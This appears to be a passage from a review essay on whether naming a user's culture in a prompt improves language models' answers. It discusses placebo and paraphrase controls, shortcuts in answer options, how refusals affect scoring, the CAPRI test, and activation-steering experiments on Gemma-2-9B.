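*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compared cultural details in prompts with placebos, just as drug trials compare a treatment with a placebo. It gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 nine kinds of personal detail. Four suggest a culture: a country, a name, a food and a word for a relative. The five placebos were a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, such as "Japan" for country or "sushi" for food, and five wordings.

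The researchers added these details to 50 questions from each of four datasets. Two depend on culture. EtiCor covers regional etiquette, and CALI asks whether one statement follows from another, with separate answers for the United States and India. The questions from the other two should not depend on culture. They cover science and economics, from the general knowledge test MMLU, and everyday moral judgements, from ETHICS.

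A model that used the details sensibly would change its answers mainly when a cultural detail came before a cultural question. GPT-4 came closest. The other three models changed their answers by similar amounts whether or not the detail or the dataset was cultural. On MMLU, naming India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers, the fewest for any country, while mentioning biryani changed 14. The largest change was 15 answers, or 30%.

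These figures count changed answers, and a changed answer can be better, worse or just as wrong as before. Mukherjee and colleagues did not report whether cultural details raised average accuracy on EtiCor or CALI, which would be the closest equivalent to the gain from naming a culture. They compared accuracy between cues only on the two neutral datasets. If a cue made a model answer for a particular culture, "Japan" and "sushi" should have had similar effects. For Llama on MMLU, the correlation between accuracy with countries and accuracy with the matching foods was 0.57, but between countries and matching names it was −0.18. Most correlations were below 0.15.

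Some of Llama's replies show how an irrelevant detail can change its answer. One question asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama replied that the sentence was grammatically correct and chose "acceptable". It answered the question as a moral one when the language was Java, and chose "non-acceptable".

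The placebos were not perfectly neutral, since a disease or hobby can be more common in some regions than in others. Some of the ETHICS questions on which GPT-4's answers varied most were also dilemmas that cultures might resolve differently. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues question cultural prompts only for models whose answers are unstable when given arbitrary cues.

A later study with placebos found clearer effects of the relevant details. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate how polite or offensive texts were. Some prompts described a rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education. As placebos, others gave a height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the rater enjoyed. Gender, race and age notably influenced the ratings. The ratings have no correct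 answer, so the result doesn't concern accuracy, but one control prompt would also suit factual questions. It described "a person of any gender, any race, any age", which keeps the form of the sentence but removes the information. The cultural equivalent would be "I live in a country".

Rewording the question provides another baseline. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed the model's answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing the questions while keeping the medical facts the same changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. When they reanalysed an earlier dataset of altered medical prompts against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected gender bias in a task about people's occupations, so it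 doesn't erase all real effects.

Yang and colleagues advise comparing an edit with a baseline that changes the same share of the text, because larger edits affect models more. This matters for cultural frames because the questions are often short. For example, "I live in Turkey" adds four words to a question that may have only ten.

A prompt that names a culture may also include other instructions. The cultural prompt that Al Ghussin and colleagues used for short answers also asked for a concise answer without explanation, so that instruction, as well as the region's name, could have changed the score.

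### How much can irrelevant text change accuracy?

Random changes to individual answers tend to cancel out in the average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on four general benchmarks after adding about 10,000 tokens (units of text) of meaningless letter strings before the questions. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, though it rose by 8.5 points in one and fell by 5.9 in another.

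They also measured how much accuracy changed on each question, using repeated answers. If Δ_i is the change on question *i* and there are *N* questions, then

average change = (1/*N*) Σ Δ_i, and instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ_i|.

If accuracy rises by 20 points on one question and falls by 20 on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. GPT-5.5's average accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 0.6 points, while its instability was 4.9 points after a correction for sampling noise. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found the same pattern with paraphrased questions, where newly wrong answers often offset newly right ones.

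Such changes are large enough to matter for the gains of a few points on IndoCulture and ArabCulture. But a cultural frame is far shorter than the meaningless text, and Zhang and colleagues found that instability tends to increase with length.

Their results also suggest a way to separate the two effects. Accuracy changed on different questions for each model, and the average correlation between models was 0.00 on two of the benchmarks. If naming Turkey helps because of what the name means, different models should tend to improve on the same questions.

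A simple calculation shows why disruption can't explain the largest gains. Suppose the added text makes a model guess at random on a share *r* of the questions, regardless of whether it would have answered them correctly. If *a* is its original accuracy and *c* is the chance level, then

new accuracy = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rc* = *a* + *r*(*c* − *a*).

Words that merely disrupt a model's usual answers move its accuracy towards chance. On Veselovsky and colleagues' city questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 46.6% when the prompt didn't name a culture. Guessing on every question would have raised that score by only 3.4 points, to 50%, but naming the culture raised it by 53.4 points, to 100%.

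If the added words disrupt some answers, they lower the accuracy of a model that already scores well. GPT-4o scored 88.5% on ArabCulture's three-option questions with no place named. Guessing at random on 5% of them would lower its accuracy by about 2.8 points, more than the 1.5 points it gained from the place name with English instructions. With such disruption, the benefit of the name itself could be larger than the measured gain.

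Veselovsky and colleagues did not test an irrelevant sentence. Their closest test added a sentence naming the user's language, which is about as long as their usual frame. The two small Llamas gained far less from this sentence than from the country's name, so adding a sentence about the user was not enough to produce most of the models' gain. The comparison is imperfect because naming a language also hints at a country.

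### Shortcuts in the answer options

When a question offers one American option and one local option, a model can answer correctly by rejecting the American one. After "I live in Turkey", it could choose Istanbul over Chicago just by recognizing that Chicago is American. The same rule would work for France, Russia and Bangladesh.

Veselovsky and colleagues recognized this problem while studying whether they could change Gemma-2-9B's answers by altering its internal activations, which is why they made their five-option version. They added options to the existing questions about names and cities, and had OpenAI's o3-mini-high write new questions about local customs with an answer for each country.

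A model that only rejected the American option would have to guess among the other four and would be right 25% of the time. Gemma's framed scores outside the United States were all above 80%, so this shortcut can't explain them, although the researchers ran this control on only one model.

The five-option version also partly tests the effect of naming the wrong country. The names and cities questions have the same wording for every country, but the correct option changes with the country in the prompt. An effect shared by all added sentences could not lead the model to choose the French option for France and the Russian one for Russia.

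A model could also use a subtler shortcut and choose the option most closely associated with the country's name. Chiu and colleagues beat chance on a four-option test this way. For a question about a city, this association is almost the same as the knowledge being tested. But for a question about the most common alcoholic drink in Turkey, a model could pick rakı over whiskey because rakı is Turkish, without knowing how much of it people drink. Adding options from more foreign countries doesn't solve this problem. Options such as rakı, beer and wine would be a better test, because people in Turkey drink all three.

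The gain remains when models answer in their own words instead of choosing from options. In Arif and colleagues' study of everyday situations, all three models gained more from the culture's name when they wrote advice freely than when they chose between two options.

Part of that difference comes from guessing. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so each extra point of knowledge adds only half a point of accuracy. Doubling the two-option gains to correct for this gives 11.4 points for Llama, 11.8 for Gemma and 22.8 for Qwen. The corrected gains are close to the free-answer gains for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's free-answer gain is still about twice its corrected gain. If the country's name helped mainly by making one option easier to pick, the gain should have been smaller for free answers than with two options.

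Writing an answer is also harder than choosing one because there are many more possible outputs, as Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?*. They reversed the usual task by having models infer readers' backgrounds from what those readers found difficult in English book reviews. This keeps the culture out of the prompt, but it tests a different ability from answering questions about that culture.

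Models may also choose some option letters more often than others, whatever the answers say. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, found that this bias affected scores on MMLU. If the added words change which letter a model favors, accuracy can change even if the model interprets the question the same way. Asking every question with the options in different orders, as Veselovsky and colleagues did, largely prevents this.

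### Is one associated word enough?

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested whether a single word could replace the full frame. They put a randomly chosen word for a local dish, city, currency or object before each question. The words for Bangladesh were "biriyani", "Dhaka", "taka" and "rickshaw", and those for France were "baguette", "Paris", "euro" and "guillotine".

They then recalculated the explicit–implicit gap, using the prompt with the extra word in place of the unframed prompt. A smaller gap means that the word achieved more of what naming the country does. For Aya in Bengali, the gap fell from 68 to 28 points, and for GPT-4o in Bengali it fell from 15 to 6. The averages over the five countries were:

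| Model | Gap without a word | Gap with a word | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 39 | 27 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 37 | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 7 | 9 |

(The reductions use unrounded averages.)

Adding a culturally specific word closed about half of the average gap for most models, but less than a third for the base Llama, and the gap grew slightly in three of the 35 combinations of model and country. The researchers' conclusion that such a word is enough to make a model answer for that culture is therefore too strong as a general claim.

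The reduction is easier to interpret than the gap itself, because the same framed English score appears in both calculations and cancels out:

reduction = A(local, with word) − A(local, without word).

Here A is accuracy and "local" is the language of the question. Adding one word to the Bengali prompts raised Aya's accuracy by about 40 points without changing the language. The median gain across all 35 combinations was about 14 points.

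The most direct explanation is that the model uses the added word as evidence of where the user is. A user who mentions Dhaka or taka in a Bengali prompt is more likely to be in Bangladesh, so the model answers for that country. Some of the words are weak evidence, since many countries use the euro and people eat biryani across South Asia. Outside the United States, Bangladesh had the largest remaining gap for six of the seven models, perhaps because of weak cues, although poor Bengali could also be responsible.

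The other reading is that the model only matches the added word to an option. With "Istanbul" at the start of the prompt, a model could choose Istanbul over Chicago by copying. Exact matches should be rare, because only one of the four words is a city, city questions make up 28% of the test, and their options come from each country's 20 largest cities. If the test uses those cities equally often, the city word would match an option in about 0.35% of all prompts (1/4 × 0.28 × 1/20). Looser associations are much more common. "Borscht" is more closely associated with Sergey than with Bill, so a model could choose the Russian name without inferring anything about the user.

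The experiment can't tell us whether the model made an inference about the user or a loose association, since both would lead to the same option. It also didn't test a placebo word, such as "chair". This is a particular problem for Aya in Bengali, where accuracy without a named culture was at most 32%. If adding any word made Aya guess at random, its score would rise to 50%, which would account for at least 18 points of the 40-point gain.

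A better test would use questions where the option most associated with the cue is wrong. It could also vary the strength of the evidence about the user's culture. Miao and colleagues wrote their conversations in six versions, ranging from no cultural information to "I am from [country]", including one version that ends just after the first cue. A similar series with factual questions would show whether one cue produces the full gain or whether accuracy keeps rising with more evidence.

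### Refusals

GPT-4o often refused to answer unframed questions about cities and names. These refusals can greatly increase the measured gain, but they don't show whether the model knows, for example, that Istanbul is in Turkey. Refusals were much less common on the other two sets of questions. GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 9% of the generated questions and 4% of those from CulturalBench.

Suppose a model refuses 64% of unframed city questions, as GPT-4o did, and gets 80% of the others right. With the country named, it answers every question correctly. The gain depends on how researchers count the refusals:

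| Treatment of refusals | Unframed accuracy | Framed accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 29% | 100% | 71 |
| Give half credit, as for a random guess | 61% | 100% | 39 |
| Leave out | 80% | 100% | 20 |

If the model refuses a share *r* of unframed questions and answers a share *a* of the others correctly, its accuracy on unframed questions is (1 − *r*)*a* when refusals count as errors and *a* when they are excluded. If it never refuses a framed question, the gain from framing is larger by *ra* when refusals count as errors, or 51 points in this example.

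Refusals could also have a substantial effect on GPT-4o's overall gain. If the model refused at the published rates in every language and every refusal counted as an error, the gain would be at least 20 points, compared with about 12 from the published averages.

Leaving out refusals can mislead too, because a model may answer only the easier questions. Comparing accuracy on questions the model answered both with and without the frame would partly avoid this.

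The single-word experiment has the same problem. If adding "baklava" made GPT-4o refuse less often, its accuracy could rise without any change in which option it ranked highest. Veselovsky and colleagues published refusal rates only for prompts without context.

Naming a country in the prompt can also make a model less likely to answer directly. Mukherjee and colleagues noticed that Mistral answered directly when the prompt mentioned the United States or Canada, but tended to avoid taking the role of someone from Cuba, Papua New Guinea or Jamaica, and often added a phrase such as "as an AI language model". If this leads to fewer usable answers, the gain will look smaller for those countries even if the model has learned their customs equally well.

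### Controls for measuring the gain

No published study of the gain appears to combine all the controls needed to separate these explanations. A sound study would ask the same questions in the same language throughout and include five checks:

- An irrelevant sentence of similar length and form, such as "I live in house 44", measures the effect of adding any text. Suppose accuracy is 50% unframed, 53% with this sentence and 85% with the country named. The country's name then accounts for about 32 of the 35 points gained. Several irrelevant sentences would be better than one, since any single wording might have an unusual effect.
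- A wrong country, such as "I live in France" before a question marked for Turkey, should move answers towards the French ones. Researchers should exclude coincident answers, which would be correct under either frame. If accuracy for Turkey rises as much with "France" as with "Turkey", the name is not what helps.
- Options from several cultures prevent a model from succeeding by rejecting the American one. Some wrong options should also come from the named country, so that choosing whatever sounds Turkish isn't enough.
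- Free answers to the same questions show whether the gain depends on having options to choose from. The marking rule has to be the same for framed and unframed replies, including those that list answers for several countries.
- Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals show whether the frame corrected the model's answers or only made it willing to give one.

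## Can models work out the culture for themselves and answer accordingly?

If a model could infer a user's culture from the conversation and answer for that culture, naming the culture in the prompt would improve its accuracy little. Miao and colleagues tested these two steps separately and found that models usually identified the user's country after one or two cues, but often failed to use it in their answers unless prompted to work out the user's background first.

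### The CAPRI test

The researchers' dataset, CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), contains 4,992 short conversations in English between a user and a chatbot. Each one is about a picture and ends with a question, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

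In 3,672 of the conversations, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, area or price. Only the unit is scored, so an answer can be correct even if the model misreads the number. A French user should get degrees Celsius or euros, and an American user degrees Fahrenheit or dollars. In the other 1,320 conversations, the user asks for a time of day or a rough quantity, such as "evening" or "some", and there is no single right answer.

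Every conversation has six versions:

- the final question alone
- a full conversation with neutral phrases, such as "an online platform", in place of cues
- a conversation that stops after the first cue, when the user asks the question
- a conversation that stops after the second cue
- the full conversation with both cues
- the neutral conversation with "I am from [country]" added.

The cues include names, postal codes, newspapers and shopping sites. In one conversation, a customer called Antoine gives the phone number 06 12 34 56 78, then asks about a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

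In the first task, the model names the user's country. In the second, it answers the user's question with a number and a unit. The second prompt asks for an answer "customized to the user's preference and cultural background", so a wrong unit can't be blamed on a missing instruction to adapt. But the prompt doesn't tell the model to identify the background first.

People who had lived in the relevant countries did the second task too, and chose the right unit in 91% of 737 conversations. They were right in only 75% of the 124 American conversations mixed in as a check, so even people who know the conventions don't always apply them.

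### Recognizing the country without using it

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they chose the right unit about 30% to 60% of the time. One cue raised accuracy on the country to around 80%, and two made it almost perfect. Accuracy on units rose much more slowly. When the user stated the country, the gap between country and unit accuracy narrowed for every model except Llama-3.2-11B, which seemed unable to connect the country with its units.

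Unit scores start higher because eight of the ten countries use metric units for everything in the test. Based on the number of conversations of each kind, a model that always answered in metric units, and in dollars for prices, would score about 74% without inferring anything about the user. The models started below that, so some of their answers used imperial units or units that the scoring didn't accept.

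Price questions are a stricter test because each of the ten countries has its own currency, but they make up only 17% of the total. When given no conversation as context, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars. Miao and colleagues found about 113 million occurrences of "USD" in a large web collection, roughly twice as many as for all the other currencies in the test combined.

These results suggest a change to the earlier formula for the gain, (1 − *s*)(*K* − *c*), in which *s* is the probability that the model adopts the intended culture without a stated frame. Adopting a culture involves two steps, so

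*s* = *r* × *u*,

where *r* is the probability that the model recognizes the culture and *u* is the probability that it then answers for that culture. Suppose *K* is 0.9, *c* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.95. If *u* is 0.6, then *s* is 0.57 and naming the culture brings a gain of 28 points. If *u* rises to 0.95, the gain falls to about 6 points, even though the model knows no more about the culture and recognizes it no more often. (These values are invented.)

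Llama's results show that a model can fail to use the culture even when the user states it.

The same problem appeared in a small test in other languages. Miao and colleagues translated the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese for users from South Korea, France and Brazil. Qwen3-VL-32B easily inferred the country from the language, even when it saw only the final question. But with only that question, it still gave 29% of prices in US dollars, compared with 5% when the conversation contained both cues.

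### Reasoning before answering

Miao and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering. In one version, the models used their ordinary reasoning mode. In the other, the prompt also told them to infer the user's cultural background first. The researchers call this pragmatic reasoning, after the idea that a pragmatic speaker chooses words the listener will understand.

Ordinary reasoning improved the choice of units, and the added instruction improved it much more. With the instruction, the best reasoning model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it named the right country. Unit accuracy can exceed country accuracy because a model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a Portuguese one will still answer correctly in Celsius.

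Larger models benefited more. With the instruction and just one cue, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose the right units almost as often as it identified the right country. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B came close to this, while smaller models from the same families still often recognized the country but didn't use its units.

The models' written reasoning shows a similar difference. The researchers searched it for explicit links between the user's country and the choice of unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". With the instruction, they found such links in 71% of the reasoning texts from Qwen3-VL-8B and 97% of those from the 32B model. For Gemma 4, the share was 3% in the smallest model, 37% in the next and 93% in the largest. The search missed some links because it required a connecting word such as "so". In a sample of ten texts where it found only a guess about the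 user's country, nine also linked the country to the unit in other words.

*CultureForest* provides similar evidence about model size from questions on social norms. It tested separately whether each model knew the relevant norms. Knowing them made almost no difference to accuracy on the questions for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, but it made a clear difference for those with 4 billion or more.

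Miao and colleagues' instruction doesn't name a country or a unit, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. The larger models must already have been able to recognize the country and recall its conventions, but without the instruction, when they answered directly, they didn't reliably combine the two to get the right unit.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning. The instruction also directs the model to the part of the conversation that matters, and the researchers didn't test the instruction without written reasoning. For Qwen, they had to use separately trained models for direct answers and for reasoning, so the difference between the two conditions may partly reflect differences in training.

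### How far the results apply to cultural facts

Choosing a unit is more like choosing a format than recalling a fact about a culture. An oven at 40 °C is also at 104 °F, so both answers are true. Most models have probably seen many statements that France uses Celsius, but far fewer about what a groom in Aceh wears at his waist. If a model never learned a custom, working out where the user lives can't help it answer.

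Some cues also reveal the system of units directly. In one conversation, the user says it feels like 75 °F or 25 °C, depending on the country, before asking how far apart two cats are. A model could answer in the same system without inferring the country. The pictures may also influence the choice of unit, so results could differ for text-only questions.

Cues can also change answers in ways unrelated to the culture they suggest. When Miao and colleagues asked Gemini what time of day various clocks showed, the first cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. If a cue similarly moved every answer about units towards the metric system, it would raise the overall score because most of the countries are metric. Separate results for American users, or for prices, would help rule this out.

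A test of cultural taboos suggests that the problem isn't limited to units. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions about taboos with ordinary requests that contained a hidden taboo. A direct question might be whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man. It isn't, because a green hat implies his wife is unfaithful. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly, but 87% of its replies to the requests with hidden taboos overlooked or endorsed something offensive.

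Those percentages don't measure how often Gemini failed to apply a taboo it could identify. The direct questions have yes-or-no answers, so some correct answers were probably guesses, and the two sets differ in difficulty as well as form. Reasoning seems to have helped only a little. Qwen3-14B answered 70.7% of the direct questions correctly in what appears to be its non-reasoning mode and 76.3% with reasoning, while its rate of offensive replies fell from 72.5% to 67.0%.

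### Reasoning in a language tied to the culture

The language a model reasons in may also affect which facts it recalls. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, for each question, whether to reason in English or in a language associated with the culture. For example, a model could reason in Chinese about what people avoid during the Ghost Festival, even though the question and answer were in English.

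The researchers first had each model translate 200 of its own reasoning texts into 30 languages and trained it to reason in whichever language they specified. They then collected pairs of answers to questions about 45 countries and regions, one from reasoning in English and one from reasoning in another language. GPT-5-mini scored each answer against a relevant cultural fact. The researchers used the better answer in each pair to train the models further, so that they learned when to switch languages.

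Ye and colleagues compared the resulting x1 models with the originals on CulturalBench, whose questions name the culture. GPT-5-mini identified the cultural facts that each model recalled in support of the right answer and checked whether they were true.

| Model | Facts recalled per question, original | Facts recalled, x1 | Share correct, original | Share correct, x1 | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, x1 |
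|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.37 | 2.66 | 47.7% | 53.4% | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.35 | 2.77 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.56 | 3.00 | 45.8% | 56.7% | 81.3% | 82.0% |

(For the largest model, the paper gives the rise in the share correct as 7.9 points, although its two percentages differ by 10.9.)

The x1 models recalled fewer facts, but a larger share of them were correct. Multiplying the number of facts by the share correct gives a rough count of correct facts per question. This count fell from 1.6 to 1.4 for the smallest model and from 1.6 to 1.5 for the middle one, and rose from 1.6 to 1.7 for the largest. The main change was a drop of about 0.5 false facts per question. Reasoning in another language therefore seems to have made recall more selective without bringing out much more knowledge.

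The training itself may explain part of the improvement, because it rewarded answers that agreed with cultural facts. The largest model's accuracy rose by 1.7 points with reasoning off and by 0.7 points with it on. This explanation fits the smaller models less well, because their accuracy barely changed without reasoning but rose by 1.9 and 3.3 points with it.

### Does reasoning reduce the need for a stated frame?

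Reasoning, like greater model size, could shrink the gain from naming a culture by helping a model use the culture it infers, or increase the gain by improving answers when the prompt names the culture.

There is some evidence that reasoning improves answers when the prompt names the culture, but the effect is usually small. When Ye and colleagues tested the original models on CulturalBench, reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the three Qwen3 models and by 4.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. On FORK, a test of food customs, it raised accuracy by 3.6 points for Qwen3-32B and by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but lowered it slightly for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

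Other studies found less benefit from reasoning. *CultureForest* reports modest average gains, along with wider differences between countries in its two easier formats. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with reasoning in all three formats, falling from 52.8% to 49.3% when it had to judge each answer option separately. Step-by-step reasoning also mostly lowered scores in Chomphooyod and colleagues' test of Southeast Asian culture.

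Most of the evidence that reasoning helps models use a culture they have inferred comes from CAPRI, which appears to be the only published test to vary both reasoning and the strength of the cues. Its largest improvement required an instruction to consider the user's background, which an ordinary user is unlikely to give. Without any instructions, reasoning models can still favour American answers, as Grok 4 did in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test. That test didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning reduced or increased the bias.

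## What do the model's internal activations show?

If a model's parameters are public, researchers can record and change its internal calculations while it runs. Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B. On average over five countries, changing the calculations without naming the country in the prompt produced about half the accuracy gain that naming it did.

### How a steering vector works

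Each layer of a language model (Gemma-2-9B has 42) updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations.

Adding "I live in Turkey" to a prompt changes these activations. Part of the change depends on the question, but averaging over many questions mostly cancels that part and leaves what the framed prompts have in common. The result is a steering vector. Veselovsky and colleagues calculate it at layer *j* as

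v_j = (1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x in D⁺} h_j(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x in D⁻} h_j(x).

Here h_j(x) stands for the last token's activations at layer *j* for prompt *x*. D⁺ is a set of framed prompts to which the model gave the local answer. D⁻ is the same prompts without the frame, to which it gave the other answer. The researchers then give the model an unframed prompt and, as it writes its answer, replace the activations at that layer with

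h_j(x) + αv_j.

The multiplier α sets how far the vector shifts the activations and in which direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for framed prompts and (1, 2) for unframed ones. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and adding it with α = 2 to activations of (0, 4) would give (4, 2).

The researchers tried multipliers from −2 to 2 at layers 15 to 30. Adding the vector increased the share of local answers between around layer 19 and layer 28.

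### How much of the gain steering recovers

The table shows the results for vectors made from local-language prompts. The share recovered is (steered − unframed) / (framed − unframed).

| Country | Unframed | Steered | Framed | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8% | 78.9% | 89.4% | 61% |
| France | 54.7% | 64.8% | 88.4% | 30% |
| Russia | 53.2% | 75.5% | 87.7% | 65% |
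| Turkey | 55.9% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 40% |
| United States | 52.4% | 69.5% | 88.3% | 48% |

The average share is 49%. The shares for individual countries are rough, because each accuracy has a margin of error of 2 to 5 points. The steered scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer and multiplier that worked best for each country and don't mention using separate questions to choose them.

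In the earlier formula for the gain, (1 − *s*)(*K* − *c*), steering should raise *s*, the probability that the model adopts the intended culture. Steering recovers only part of the gain, perhaps because it changes only one layer, and only while the model writes its answer, whereas naming the culture in the prompt affects every layer from the start.

A vector made only from the questions about names also worked on other questions:

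| Questions | Unframed | Steered with names vector | Framed | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46.6% | 89.6% | 100.0% | 81% |
| Names | 55.2% | 77.1% | 91.4% | 60% |
| Generated by o1-preview | 48.4% | 62.4% | 84.4% | 39% |
| CulturalBench | 74.2% | 79.8% | 88.2% | 40% |

The names vector can't contain facts about festivals or drinks, so the model must already have had whatever information it used to answer those questions. But steering recovered the most on cities, where a correct answer takes very little knowledge. The CulturalBench score rose by only 5.6 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

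Vectors also transferred between languages. A vector made from English prompts increased the share of local answers to questions in other languages, and subtracting it made the answers more American. For Russia and Turkey, the English vector did better than the local-language one.

The researchers also made a vector from language alone by subtracting the activations for English prompts from those for their translations. It raised accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. In the model's activations, as in its answers, the language of the prompt seems to be a weaker signal of the culture than naming the culture.

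### What a correct steered answer implies

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. If steering leads Gemma to choose rakı over whiskey, the link between rakı and Turkey must already be in the model. The same follows if Gemma chooses rakı after reading "I live in Turkey", because those words contain no facts about drinks either. Turkey's own vector therefore adds little to the argument for latent knowledge, since it supplies the country just as the words do.

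A vector made from other countries' prompts is more informative. For each country, Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors of the other four and called the result a universal vector. If the average that leaves out Turkey still leads to Turkish answers, the model must be getting the country from the language of the question. That would mean it could already recognize the country but wasn't using that information. On questions with two answer options, universal vectors recovered 12% to 46% of the gain from naming the country, and 28% on average.

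However, a universal vector might work only by pushing the model away from American answers. The results on questions about the United States support this suspicion. The vector worked best there with a multiplier of −2, so the researchers had to subtract it to get more American answers.

They therefore repeated the test on their five-option questions:

| Country | Unframed | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Framed |
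|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The universal vector recovered 27% of the gain on average, almost the same as with two options. This time adding it also helped on the American questions, which couldn't happen if the vector only suppressed American answers.

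Suppression could still explain some of the improvement elsewhere. Suppose the vector stopped Gemma from choosing the American option, and those answers went to the other four options in proportion to their existing shares. Accuracy for Turkey would rise from 28.5% to 44.1% if Gemma had previously chosen the American option about 35% of the time. The published scores don't show how often it did.

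France is a clear exception, since neither vector raised its score much above the 25% expected from rejecting the American option and guessing among the rest. The researchers chose the best of 28 combinations of layer and multiplier for each country, so France's 6-point increase is weak evidence that the vector worked.

Steering also seems geographically imprecise. When the researchers applied Turkey's vector to an English request for a traditional dance, Gemma described the dabke, which comes from the Levant. Asked for a local dish, it gave a recipe for muhammara, which it called Syrian. With Bangladesh's vector, it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector can steer a model to roughly the right region but the wrong country. That may be enough to choose between options from Turkey, France, Russia, Bangladesh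 and the United States, but not between Turkish and Syrian ones.

### Effects on stories and general knowledge

Naming a country in the prompt can make a model's writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open-ended requests, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. They used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the responses were. Naming the country raised the average similarity for every model, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma-2-9B but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

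Steering had a smaller effect. In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, similarity averaged 0.331 for unframed prompts, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 for framed prompts. (Another table in the paper gives a lower framed score for English, which would reduce the framed average to about 0.363.)

GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts for stereotyping, and rated framed texts as more stereotyped than unframed ones in all five languages. Steered texts scored lower than framed ones in every language except French, but the margins of error overlap in all but English, where steered texts scored 0.156 and framed texts 0.403. GPT-4o rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, though the difference was clear only in Bengali. No one from these cultures checked GPT-4o's judgements.

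If a frame pushes a model towards typical answers, it could help on many of the factual questions. When a question asks for a country's most common drink, for example, the typical answer is the right one.

Steering also lowered Gemma's scores on two other tests. With the vector added at layer 25 and a multiplier of 2, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points from 68.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 8 to 11 points from 65.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The American vector lowered both scores too, so the losses don't come only from moving the model away from American assumptions. They suggest that steering disrupts some of the model's other knowledge. If so, the share of the gain that steering recovers may understate what the model knows. The researchers didn't run these two tests with a stated frame, so it isn't clear whether a frame would also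 lower the scores.

Other results suggest that how much steering harms performance depends on the model and method. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) steered the smaller Gemma-2-2B with vectors made by a related averaging method. MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.6% to about 57%, but written answers to cultural questions became much worse. For unframed questions in Portuguese, the average score from a model judge fell from 5.2 to 2.5 out of 10.

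On multiple choice, the same vectors raised unframed accuracy in Portuguese from 21.9% to 35.2%, while naming the country without steering raised it only to 26.2%. In Arabic, the vectors had no effect on average. The scores are low enough that some of the Portuguese gain may come from the model answering in the required format more often. Bounhar and colleagues got better results on written answers from vectors trained on example answers. Those results are weaker evidence of latent knowledge because such training can teach a model new facts.

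### Steering on harder questions and in free writing

Steering has recovered less on questions about everyday customs. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, removed the country names from BLEnD's multiple-choice questions and asked them in six languages, using a version of Gemma 3 12B they had trained on translated instructions. Adding a framed-minus-unframed vector at a middle layer raised average accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%.

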